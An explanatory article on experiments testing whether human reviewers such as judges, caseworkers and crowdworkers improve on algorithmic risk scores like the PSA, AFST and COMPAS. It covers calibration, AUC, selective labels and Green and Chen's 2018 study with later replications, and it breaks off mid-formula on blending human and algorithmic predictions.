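# Experiments on whether human reviewers improve algorithmic risk assessments

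## Risk scores and the person who reviews them

A risk assessment is a statistical estimate of the chance that a particular person will have a specified bad outcome, such as missing a court date, defaulting on a loan or coming to harm at home. It may be a percentage, a score on a short scale or a recommendation. Courts, lenders and child welfare agencies use these estimates to sort people, but often a human reviewer, such as a judge, loan officer or caseworker, sees the estimate and makes the final prediction or decision. Some laws require a reviewer, on the theory that a person will catch the formula's mistakes.

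Researchers have been running experiments, mostly since 2018, to test whether human reviewers improve algorithmic risk assessments. Green and Chen (2020) argue in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a summary of two such experiments, that the reviewer's decision is what should be evaluated, because the algorithm usually only informs it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on courts, that most risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning.

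### From file to decision

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a bicycle, and a judge must decide whether he waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge has his scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a real points-based tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy, built for US judges from the records of 1.5 million cases. According to the foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the tool uses nine factors covering age, the current charge and the person's record, and leaves out race, ethnicity and geography. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) describes how court staff in San Francisco enter the nine facts by hand. Software then calculates the scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes the tool's guides, forbids scoring on paper in its *PSA Requirements* (2022).

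Suppose the man is under 23 and has a pending charge, one misdemeanor conviction, one missed hearing last year and nothing else on his record. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points. For "failure to appear", he gets 1 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing. These 4 points convert to a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For "new criminal arrest", he gets 2 for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing. These 7 points convert to a score of 5 out of 6. He also gets 2 points for violent arrest, below the 4 needed to raise the tool's "violence flag". A missed hearing counts as a failure to appear only if it led the court to issue a warrant or something similar. A new criminal arrest is any new arrest, whether or not the person committed a crime.

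The scores then go to the judge, who, according to Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, also considers the arguments of the prosecutor and defence and the man's circumstances. Local courts write a table that matches scores to conditions of release, but Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* states that the judge keeps full discretion. The judge may release the man with or without conditions, or keep him in jail.

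Loan applications are handled in much the same way. A model trained on past loans estimates the applicant's chance of default, and a loan officer approves or refuses the application. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls that, as a graduate student, he advised a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. The predicted outcome is about as clear as such outcomes get, because a borrower either repays or does not.

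Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016 to help staff decide which reports about children to investigate. It was the first automated predictive model to aid decisions in child protection, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). State law requires an investigation of every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse, but a report of neglect, such as a teacher's report that a pupil comes to school hungry and unwashed, goes to a call screener. The screener gathers the details, looks up the household in county records and runs the tool. For each child in the home, the AFST estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The screener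 sees only the highest result, as a number from 1 to 20. Each number covers five per cent of referrals, with 20 marking those at highest risk.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024) described rules under which the software shows a notice instead of the number for some high and low scores. A score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the home brings up a "high-risk" notice, and the software defaults to an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 with no child under seven brings up a "low-risk" notice, and the default is no investigation. Supervisors can override either default. The investigator who later visits the home never sees the score. The screener, as Rittenhouse and her colleagues note, never finds out what became of the family and so has little chance to learn from mistakes.

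The AFST predicts removal by court order, which is a decision officials make, although the county's own web page, Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child experiencing harm. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the technical report on the tool's second version, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) concede that such a model may be predicting how the system responds rather than how much danger a child is in, so they checked it against hospital records. The odds of a hospital encounter for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after any other, so the score does track something beyond officials' behavior. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for others (1.89).

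COMPAS, another tool that comes up often in the experiments, is a commercial product of Equivant, formerly Northpointe, that estimates the risk of reoffending. Its development began in 1998, and it became the standard example in arguments about racial bias after the news organisation ProPublica examined it in 2016. Equivant discloses little about how COMPAS works, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum.

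### What a good score still gets wrong

In this invented example, a court releases 100 people, and a tool has given each of them one of three estimates of the risk of missing court.

| Estimated risk | People | Missed court | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40 | 6 | 34 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate, the share of all cases in which the bad outcome occurs, is 30%. The score is perfectly calibrated, which means that its stated risks match what happened. For example, six of the 40 people scored at 15% missed court, which is 15% of them. But calibration describes groups, so a judge can't use it to tell which 12 of the 20 people in the top band will miss court.

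A judge must decide what to do with each person, so someone has to set a threshold for who counts as risky. Suppose the court flags only the top band, which contains 20 of 100 people. Twelve of them miss court, and the other eight are false positives, people treated as risky who would have appeared. Among the 80 people treated as safe, 18 miss court, and these are the false negatives. That makes 26 errors in 100 cases. If the court lowers the threshold to flag the middle band too, false negatives fall from 18 to 6, but false positives rise from 8 to 36. Statistics alone can't determine which threshold is better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative, since it depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who then misses court.

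The share of correct predictions can also be misleading. If the court flags only people in the top band, it is right 74 times out of 100, but it would be right 70 times if it flagged nobody. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. If fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one person who missed court and one who did not. The person who missed court has the higher score in 1,152 pairs, the lower score in 312, and the same score in 636. Half of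 636 is 318, so the AUC is (1,152 + 318) / 2,100 = 0.70.

The invented table, with its 26 errors under one line and 42 under the other, is realistic for a decent tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, which found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The larger studies of sentencing tools found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. The AFST's developers measured an AUC of 0.76 for its second version. More elaborate models have not clearly beaten simple ones on crime data, perhaps because the data include little more than age, criminal record, pending charges and employment status. Calibration is harder to judge because very few validation studies report it.

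### Two separate questions

Given those errors, a reviewer could improve the results. To test whether reviewers do, the experiments compare three arrangements: the human alone, who decides without a score; the human with the algorithm, who sees the score before deciding; and the algorithm alone, whose output is the final answer.

An experiment can compare a person who uses the score with a person working alone, to test whether the score helps the person, or with the score alone, to test whether the person helps the score. People often confuse these two questions, which can have opposite answers. Suppose that on the 100 cases above, a judge working alone is right 66 times, the same judge with the score is right 71 times, and the score alone, with the line at the top band, is right 74 times. The judge gets five more cases right with the score than without it, but three fewer than the score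 alone.

A court considering a tool mainly needs to know whether its judges do better with the score than without it. A legislature that requires a human reviewer as a safeguard assumes that the reviewer will improve on the score, and evidence that judges do better with the tool than without it cannot show whether that assumption is right. Green and Chen worry that if it is wrong, the result is "an empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions bring in algorithms to correct human judgment and then ask the same humans to correct the algorithms.

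A reviewer could plausibly add something to a risk score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the algorithm's prediction as f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as age and prior convictions. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U is whatever the judge can see that the file omits, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a demeanour that means nothing. Roughly, the reviewer improves on the score if U helps the prediction more than ε harms it, and if the reviewer handles X about as well as the formula does. The quality of the tool alone doesn't show whether these conditions hold.

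A judge's decision can also depend on more than a prediction. A judge may agree that a man will probably come back to court and still detain him to deter or punish. Experiments in which people estimate risk as a percentage therefore measure something different from studies that record who went to jail, even when both involve the same score.

An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from what the algorithm indicated. A reviewer can fail by making too few overrides or too many. If a clerk forgets to enter the bicycle thief's pending charge, the thief loses 3 points and his score for a new arrest drops from 5 to 3. If the judge has the charge sheet on the desk and still goes by the 3, that is automation bias, which means following an automated recommendation when other available information shows it to be wrong. Such data entry errors do happen. Faddoul and colleagues cite a murder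 in San Francisco by a man out on bail whose low rating they trace to one.

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means discounting an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. It is easy to see aversion where there is none. The child welfare workers in Wildeman (2026), *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, seldom changed a decision to match the score, but they showed no principled resistance to the tool. Researchers need to know what happened afterwards to tell a sensible override from a stubborn one, and that information is often unavailable.

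### Outcomes that nobody sees

The table of 100 cases is simpler than real court data because the court released everyone. Real courts keep some defendants in jail, and no one learns whether those people would have come back for their hearings. Researchers call this problem selective labels. Outcomes are recorded only for people whom earlier human decision-makers chose to release, lend to or leave alone.

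When the model and the loan officers at D'Amour's lending company disagreed, he could check the model only where it was stricter. In those cases the officers had made the loan, and the repayment record showed whether the borrower defaulted. Where the model would have approved a loan that the officers refused, there was no repayment record, so he couldn't tell which decision was right. The more often a model would accept people whom the officers refused, the harder it is to tell which is better.

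The gap also affects the tools themselves. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on released defendants learns about the people a human selected, not about everyone who will later receive a score. The developers of the AFST's second version had 82,211 records of children in referrals but could build the model only on the 45,801 that the county had chosen to investigate. Statisticians have methods for filling in the missing outcomes, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all of them depend on assumptions that no one can verify.

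A court can find out whether a judge was wrong to release someone the tool rated as dangerous, but not whether a judge was wrong to jail someone the tool rated as safe, because it never sees what that person would have done if released. This complicates the study of reviewers. A laboratory experiment can avoid the problem by using only old cases in which the defendant was released and the outcome was recorded, but it then leaves out everyone a judge chose to detain.

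## How a review experiment works: the 2018 pretrial study step by step

A laboratory test of human review needs old cases with known outcomes, a risk score, and people to act as reviewers. Green and Chen ran such a test online over one week in June 2018 and reported it in *Disparate Interactions* (2019). It is a good example because it compares all three arrangements on the same pool of defendants, and because later researchers reused its payment rule and its measure of influence.

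Green and Chen stated their hypotheses before the experiment began. They expected people who saw a score to predict less accurately than the score alone, and to misjudge both their own accuracy and the score's. They also expected people to raise their predictions too readily for Black defendants and lower them too readily for white ones.

### The score and the cases

The records came from the US Department of Justice and covered 151,461 felony defendants arrested in 40 large counties between 1990 and 2009. Green and Chen kept adults who were recorded as Black or white, had complete records, and had been released before trial. That left 47,141 people. Police rearrested 15.0% of them before trial, and 20.3% failed to appear in court. Green and Chen counted either event as a "violation", whereas the PSA scores the two risks separately. At least one violation was recorded for 29.8% of the defendants.

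They then trained a model on 80% of these records using gradient boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors the earlier ones left. The model used five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions, and whether the person had missed court before. Green and Chen left out race and gender, as developers of real tools usually do. On the other 20% of the records, the model had an AUC of 0.67, which is typical of pretrial tools in use.

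They rounded each score to the nearest 10%, which gave scores from 10% to 60%. The scores were well calibrated for both races, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had statistically indistinguishable violation rates. But when defendants were counted as "risky" at a threshold of 50%, the false positive rate (the share of people with no violation who were flagged as risky) was 7.0% for Black defendants and 4.6% for white defendants.

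Green and Chen wanted an ordinary tool rather than the best possible one. Their main requirement was that it predict better than people do, because they believed real tools do. The score later predicted better than the unaided participants, which confirmed that the set-up worked but was hardly a discovery. Nobody knew beforehand how well participants who could see the score would predict.

For the experiment, the researchers picked 500 defendants from the test records, 303 Black and 197 white. To protect privacy, they used only people whose visible details matched those of at least two others in the full data. The sample's violation rate was 29.8%, the same as in the full set. However, the privacy rule excludes unusual people, whose cases might be where a human reviewer has the most to add.

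### The task

Green and Chen recruited their reviewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the instructions. Green and Chen dropped people who failed an attention check or needed more than three tries at the quiz, which left 554 participants. About 80% were white and 65.5% had at least a college degree. On average, they rated their familiarity with the criminal justice system at 2.8 out of 5.

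Each participant read short profiles of 25 defendants chosen at random from the 500. A profile gave the five facts the model used, along with the defendant's race and gender, which a judge would also see. The participant then estimated each defendant's chance of a violation, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

Software randomly assigned each participant to one of two groups. The 250 people in the control group saw only the profiles and represent the human alone. The 304 people in the treatment group saw the same kind of profile with an added sentence giving the score, and represent the human with the algorithm. Because assignment was random, a consistent difference between the groups must come from that sentence. To measure the algorithm alone, Green and Chen calculated how the score would have done on the 7,600 profiles that the treatment group judged.

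The participants saw only recorded facts, nearly all of which the model also had, so they could outperform it only by making better use of those facts. The experiment therefore tests how well people process a file. It can't show what a reviewer gains from meeting the defendant, which is one of the main reasons for having a reviewer.

The tidy profiles also made the job easier in one respect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that laboratory participants get only consistent and relevant facts, whereas a judge has to sort through police reports, victim statements and other material of uneven value. The experiment can't show whether an unaided judge would do worse than the control group for that reason or better because of the extra information.

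### Paying people for honest estimates

Participants earned $2 for finishing and up to $2 more for accuracy. Green and Chen measured accuracy by the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The prediction is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the defendant committed a violation and 0 if not.

| Prediction | Reward if no violation | Reward if violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 |
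| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

A prediction of 50% earns 0.75 whether or not the defendant commits a violation. A participant who predicts 100% instead gains 0.25 if the defendant commits one and loses 0.75 if not, so overconfidence lowers expected earnings.

The rule also gives participants the highest reward, on average, when they enter the risk they actually believe. Suppose a participant believes that a defendant's risk is 30%. If she enters 30%, she expects a reward of 0.91 seven times out of ten and 0.51 the other three times, for an average of 0.79. Entering 0% would earn her an average of 0.70, and entering 50% would earn her 0.75. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Green and Chen explained the reward rule in the tutorial and included a question about it in the quiz.

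Participants earned 8 cents times the reward for each prediction, and their average bonus was $1.54. The incentive to try hard was weak, because someone who entered 50% for all 25 defendants would have earned $1.50.

### The score helped people, and people did not help the score

| Arrangement | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Human with algorithm | 0.786 | 14.8% |
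| Algorithm alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

All the differences in the table are statistically significant. People predicted better with the score than without it, but the algorithm alone predicted better than people who saw the score. Measured by average reward, seeing the score closed about 59% of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm.

The rewards look close together because the scale is compressed. Always answering 50% earns 0.75, and the control group barely did better than that. Since 29.8% of the sample committed a violation, someone who entered 30% for every defendant without reading anything would have averaged about 0.79, slightly more than the people who saw the score. The score itself earned less than 0.02 more than this constant 30% answer.

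The participants may still have known something about risk. A person can rank defendants sensibly and earn a poor reward by setting every estimate too high, and the control group's estimates do seem to have been too high. When the score was below the control group's average prediction, the gap averaged 25 percentage points, compared with only 11 when it was above. Some of the score's benefit may have come from lowering inflated estimates, without helping participants tell defendants apart.

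The false positive rates should be read with more caution. Participants estimated the probability of a violation instead of answering yes or no, so Green and Chen counted any prediction above 50% as a yes. The score never went above 60%, so it rarely counted as a yes and could produce few false positives. Green and Chen also report no false negative rate to compare with the 10.1% false positive rate.

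Of the 304 people who saw the score, 72 (23.7%) earned a higher average reward than the score did on the same 25 cases, 37 tied with it and 195 did worse. Over so few cases, a person who departs from the score more or less at random will sometimes beat it, so this result doesn't show that the 72 were skilled reviewers whom a court could pick out and hire.

Green and Chen looked for a successful strategy for using the score and did not find one. In an optional question, 156 participants described how they had used it. Seventy-nine started from the score and adjusted it, and 58 formed their own judgment first and then considered the score. Both groups averaged 0.79. The ten people who said they copied the score did best, at 0.81, and the nine who said they ignored it did worst, at 0.77. These last two groups are tiny, but their results fit the main finding.

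### Confidence and accuracy

After the task, participants rated their confidence in their predictions from 1 to 5. In both groups, more confident participants tended to have done worse. The association was modest (p = 0.019, so chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 2% of the time).

Participants who had seen the score also rated its accuracy and fairness. By chance, the score did much better on some sets of 25 defendants than on others, with average rewards from 0.69 to 0.91, but participants' accuracy ratings were not significantly related to these differences. Green and Chen also compared the fairness ratings with the gap between the score's false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and again found no significant relationship. Participants did have a reasonable idea of how much the score had influenced them.

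Green and Chen use these results to challenge a common defence of risk tools, that judges make the final decision and can tell when to rely on the score. If people can't tell whether a series of predictions was accurate, they have little basis for choosing which predictions to override.

It is less clear that the participants did anything wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can blame poor performance on bias only if they gave participants the information that a perfectly rational person would need to find the best answer. Of 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 met this standard. Someone who rates a score's accuracy without ever learning what the defendants went on to do can't know whether the score was right about them, however carefully she thinks. The result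 may therefore reflect the information reviewers had more than how well they reasoned. Some reviewers outside experiments, including Allegheny County's call screeners, face the same limitation.

### How far the score moved people

To measure influence, Green and Chen compared three numbers for each defendant:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the control group's average prediction, t is the treatment group's average prediction, and r is the risk score. The denominator is the gap between the average unaided prediction and the score, and the numerator is how far the average prediction moved toward the score when people could see it.

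In an invented example, the control group puts a defendant's risk at 50% on average, his score is 30%, and the people who see the score predict 38% on average. Then I = (38 − 50) / (30 − 50) = −12 / −20 = 0.6, so the score moved the average prediction 60% of the way from 50% to 30%. I would be 0 if people had ignored the score and 1 if they had all adopted it.

The formula is unreliable when the score and the unaided prediction nearly agree. If c is 49%, r is 50% and t happens to be 52%, influence is 3, even though t and c differ by only 3 percentage points. Green and Chen therefore left out the 112 of the 500 defendants for whom r and c differed by less than 5 percentage points.

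For the remaining defendants, influence averaged 0.61. People gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgment, which suggests they did not dismiss it, but they would have earned more by relying on the score entirely.

Different people made the predictions behind c and t, so the formula measures how the score shifted the average prediction but can't measure how any one person changed her mind. To estimate the score's influence on a single participant, Green and Chen replaced t with that person's predictions and averaged the results over her 25 cases, but c still came from other people.

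### Black and white defendants

When the score was higher than the unaided prediction, it had more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54, p = 0.02). When the score was lower, its influence was almost identical for the two races (0.61 and 0.60). Green and Chen use the term "disparate interactions" for patterns like this, in which people respond differently to the same kind of score depending on the group of the person they are judging.

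The difference is small in predicted risk, although it is about 26% in relative terms. A higher score raised the average prediction by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a difference that fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.076). It became significant when Green and Chen analysed every prediction separately (7.7 points against 6.4, p = 0.003), but that test treats a participant's 25 predictions as independent, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

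A second analysis measured how often participants departed from the score. They entered exactly the score in 40.8% of cases for both races. They went above it in 30.0% of cases with a Black defendant and 22.0% of cases with a white one, and below it in 29.2% of cases with a Black defendant and 37.2% of cases with a white one. On average, participants' overrides raised the predicted risk for Black defendants and left it about the same for white defendants.

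To find out why, Green and Chen analyzed these departures from the score using regression, a statistical method that separates the contributions of several factors. Youth, a violent charge, more prior arrests and convictions, and an earlier failure to appear in court predicted upward departures. The defendant's race did not predict departures once the model included the other facts.

Green and Chen's explanation is that people count the same facts twice. For example, a 35-year-old with six convictions might have a score of 40%, which already takes those convictions into account. A participant who notices the convictions and enters 50% has counted them again. In the sample, Black defendants had 2.3 prior convictions on average and white defendants 1.5, and 33.0% of Black defendants had missed court before, against 19.3% of white defendants. A reviewer who counted these facts twice would therefore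 raise the estimates of Black defendants more often, even without looking at race.

Double-counting doesn't explain everything. Green and Chen ran another regression on influence, and for defendants whose score was above the unaided prediction, influence was linked to race, as well as to a violent charge and prior convictions. Because one analysis found a direct link with race and the other did not, it is too simple to say either that participants were biased against Black defendants or that race made no difference.

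The accuracy results were more similar for Black and white defendants. Seeing the score closed about 59% of the gap in average reward for Black defendants and about 60% for white defendants. Participants who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants, about twice the 9.0% rate for white defendants.

### Testing the method

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, ran a similar study partly to find out how much these results depend on the experiment's design. They used records of 117,464 people sentenced in Pennsylvania courts, 41.9% of whom were rearrested within three years. Their tool was a Lasso model, a kind of regression that shrinks or drops weak predictors, with an AUC of about 0.70. Unlike Green and Chen, they included race as an input, because the models they tried without it overestimated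 the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones.

The study's 531 participants also came from Mechanical Turk, after roughly 900 others failed an attention check. Each participant judged 40 people. For each person, they estimated the chance of rearrest as a percentage and answered yes or no to whether the person was rearrested. For the first 14 people, participants worked without the tool and learned after each answer whether the person was rearrested. For the remaining 26, they saw the tool's estimate but got no feedback.

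The two answers often disagreed. When participants who had seen the tool's estimate put the risk below 50%, they still predicted a rearrest 26% of the time. Only about a third of participants consistently said yes above 50% and no below it. This is a problem for any study that converts percentages into predictions using a 50% cutoff. When Fogliato and colleagues applied that cutoff to their own data, they got a false positive rate of 40.8%, compared with 49.2% from the participants' yes-or-no answers.

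Green and Chen's false positive rates rest on the same conversion, so they can't show how often participants would have called a harmless person dangerous. Their comparison of participants with the algorithm is even less reliable. In the Pennsylvania study, the tool's false positive rate was 18% with the cutoff at 50%, against 50.6% for participants who saw its estimates. When Fogliato and colleagues lowered the tool's cutoff until it predicted rearrest as often as the participants did, its false positive rate rose to 47%, so nearly all of the gap had come from the choice of cutoff. This problem doesn't affect the Brier rewards in the 2018 study, because Green and Chen calculated them directly from the percentages.

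The 2018 design may also have caused anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to the first number they see. Green and Chen showed the score and the profile together, so an influence of 0.61 might reflect anchoring more than considered use of the advice. Fogliato and colleagues therefore showed the tool's estimate along with the profile to only about half of their participants. The rest made their own prediction first, then saw the estimate and could revise.

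People who saw the estimate at once gave final answers that were on average 16.1 percentage points away from it, compared with 13.3 for those who answered first. Anchoring would have had the opposite effect. Accuracy was practically the same (57.4% and 57.6%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people who have already given an opinion feel freer to accept advice, while people who see the estimate immediately want to show that they aren't just copying it, but they did not test this explanation. The order of presentation may matter in other settings. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) compared several display formats.

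The timing data are harder to dismiss. Participants judged most cases in under 10 seconds. The average was 15 seconds, but long breaks on a few cases raised it. These figures include quick second answers from people revising an earlier one. Among participants who answered each case only once, the median was about 12 seconds, still very little time to read and weigh a criminal record. The 2018 participants can't have been much more deliberate. Half of them finished the whole study, including the tutorial and surveys, in 12 minutes or less, which leaves under 30 seconds for each of the 25 profiles.

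Careless, rushed answers do not seem to explain the results of the Pennsylvania study. When Fogliato and colleagues dropped the fastest predictions, their main conclusions held. People who spent longer on the survey were slightly more accurate, but mainly because a few who rushed did very badly. These checks still don't show what a reviewer would do with half an hour and a sense that someone's liberty was at stake.

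The study also compared participants' predictions of rearrest with judges' decisions, using Pennsylvania records of who was sent to jail or prison. Each step up the state's offence gravity scale was associated with 63% higher odds of incarceration, but only 5% higher odds that a participant would predict rearrest. Among people with drug charges, judges incarcerated 68% of those facing felonies and 21% of those facing misdemeanors, although the two groups' rearrest rates were almost equal (47% and 45%). Judges were clearly weighing the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk, so a tool that changes their view of the risk may have little effect on their sentences.

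This objection has less force before trial. Sentencing is partly about punishment, whereas a pretrial judge is mainly concerned with whether the defendant will return to court and avoid rearrest. In one set of court records that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. But a pretrial judge still has to decide how much risk is too much, and Green and Chen's participants never faced that choice. Green and Chen later studied decisions directly in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020).

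*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues more broadly that online workers lack judges' training and professional commitments, so it is unclear whether the workers' answers reveal anything useful about courts. Fogliato and colleagues are less pessimistic about predictions specifically. They would not be surprised if judges who took their survey produced much the same pattern of risk estimates.

Green and Chen concede that judges might behave differently from the participants. They note that judges have more experience and that, in one survey, fewer than 10% believed a statistical tool could predict better than they could, so the score may influence judges less than it influenced the participants. But judges also see a defendant's name and face, which could make racial differences larger than they were with written profiles. The task took only about 20 minutes, so the results can't show how people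 treat a tool after using it for a year.

### What holds up

People also predicted less accurately than the tool in the Pennsylvania study, which used different defendants, a different model and a different outcome. Participants who saw the tool's estimate were right 57.5% of the time, while the tool was right 66.3% of the time. Their AUC was 0.62 and the tool's was 0.70, a gap that a general habit of guessing high can't explain. They fell short even though Fogliato and colleagues had also told them the base rate, explained calibration and shown them a chart of how well calibrated the tool was. As in the 2018 study, some individuals did better than the tool, with 31% of participants more accurate in Pennsylvania.

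The evidence that seeing a score helps looks weaker. Among participants who answered before and after seeing the tool's estimate, accuracy went from 56.7% to 57.6%, not a significant change, though their AUC improved from 0.60 to 0.63. They moved their percentages toward the tool's, with an average influence of 0.37, but changed their yes-or-no answer in only 10.2% of cases. A researcher who collected only the yes-or-no answers might have concluded that the tool made little difference.

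Green and Chen's claim that people don't know how well they are doing holds only when they get no feedback. While participants were getting feedback, their guesses about their own accuracy matched their actual accuracy reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.49. Once the feedback stopped, the correlation fell to −0.05, which is effectively zero. The Pennsylvania data do not support the stronger 2018 result that confident people do worse, but the two studies asked slightly different questions. The 2018 study asked participants how confident they were, while the Pennsylvania study asked what share of their answers were correct.

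The racial result did not replicate. Fogliato and colleagues found that the tool had about the same influence for Black and white offenders, including in cases where its estimate was higher than the unaided one. This doesn't clearly refute the earlier result, because the experiments differed. The Pennsylvania tool, for example, took race into account. Fogliato and colleagues also used a strict significance threshold of 0.001 to guard against false positives. Green and Chen's difference in influence, with its p-value of 0.02, would not have met that threshold either. On this evidence, disparate interactions are a possibility that courts should check for, but the 26% figure is not an established property of human reviewers.

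## Why a reviewer who sees the score can still predict worse than the score

A participant who copied the score on every profile would have predicted exactly as well as the algorithm. People in the 2018 pretrial study saw the score and still did worse, so their departures from it must have made their predictions worse overall. How well people predict on their own partly explains this.

### Predicting without a score

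*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) reports the best-known test of unaided prediction. Each of 400 people recruited on Mechanical Turk read 50 short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. A description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and adult and juvenile record. Participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and 20 people judged each of the 1,000 defendants. Individual participants were right about 62% of the time, and COMPAS about 65%.

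The claim that laypeople match COMPAS rests mainly on pooled judgments. When Dressel and Farid took the majority answer of the 20 people who judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%. The pooled answers also ranked defendants about as well as COMPAS did, with an AUC of 0.71 against 0.70. Pooling helps because individual errors tend to cancel out. But a courtroom normally has one judge, so individual accuracy is a better guide to how a reviewer would perform. COMPAS was more accurate than individuals, and Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, point out that the difference was statistically significant.

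The result looked even more striking because the article described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, while participants had only a few facts. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, Equivant disputes that number, saying that most of the 137 items measure a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk tools, also argued that tidy descriptions and feedback made the task too easy. After every answer, participants saw whether they were right and their accuracy so far, which let them work out what mattered as they went.

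Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of feedback in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. They randomly assigned 645 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, to get feedback after each case or no feedback. Each participant estimated the probability of reoffending for 50 people on a 30-point scale and received a bonus for accuracy based on the Brier reward. The researchers counted any estimate above 50% as a prediction that the person would reoffend. On the data Dressel and Farid had used, where 48% of defendants reoffended, participants were again about as accurate as COMPAS. They were right 64% of the time with feedback and 62% without it, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a simple regression model that the researchers fitted to the same facts.

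The algorithms predicted more accurately than participants in the other three datasets. One covered rearrest for violent crime among the same Broward County defendants, with a base rate of 11%. The other two covered people assessed with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used tool for sentencing and probation, and had base rates of 29% and 9%. For violent rearrest, COMPAS and the regression model were each right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

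Predicting that nobody will be rearrested would also be right 89% of the time. People did worse than even that because they expected far too many rearrests, although the researchers repeatedly told them the base rate. Feedback corrected much of the error. For people who received feedback, Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on each person's last 10 cases, after most of the learning had happened.

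Feedback can teach people to lower their estimates in general, but a reviewer also has to tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Lin and colleagues tested this ability separately, using participants who got no feedback. With only a few facts about each defendant, people ranked defendants roughly as well as the regression model did. When the descriptions covered ten LSI-R risk factors, including employment and substance use, the model's rankings improved but the people's hardly changed. In the dataset with the 9% base rate, the half of defendants that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of those who were later reincarcerated, compared with 50% expected from random sorting. The equivalent figure was 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the regression model.

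Dressel and Farid rejected the criticism that feedback made their study unrealistic. Farid told Scientific American, for *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*, that judges and probation officers learn a lot about people over the years, so untrained participants with feedback may be a fair stand-in for them. Lin and colleagues answer that judges may never find out what happened to the people they sentenced or released. When judges do see a released defendant again, it is usually because something went wrong, which could easily lead them to overestimate risk, as the participants without feedback did.

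### When a weaker opinion improves a stronger one

Reviewers who predict less accurately than the score when working without it can still improve the score's predictions if the reviewers and the score make different mistakes.

The error for each defendant is the prediction minus the outcome. Let a be the algorithm's root-mean-square error (the square root of its average squared error), and let h be the human's. The overlap between the two sets of errors, q, is the average product of the human's error and the algorithm's error, divided by a × h. If both sets of errors average zero, q is their ordinary correlation.

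Now blend the two predictions, giving weight w to the human and 1 − w to the algorithm. The average squared error of the blend is

(1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)qah + w²h²

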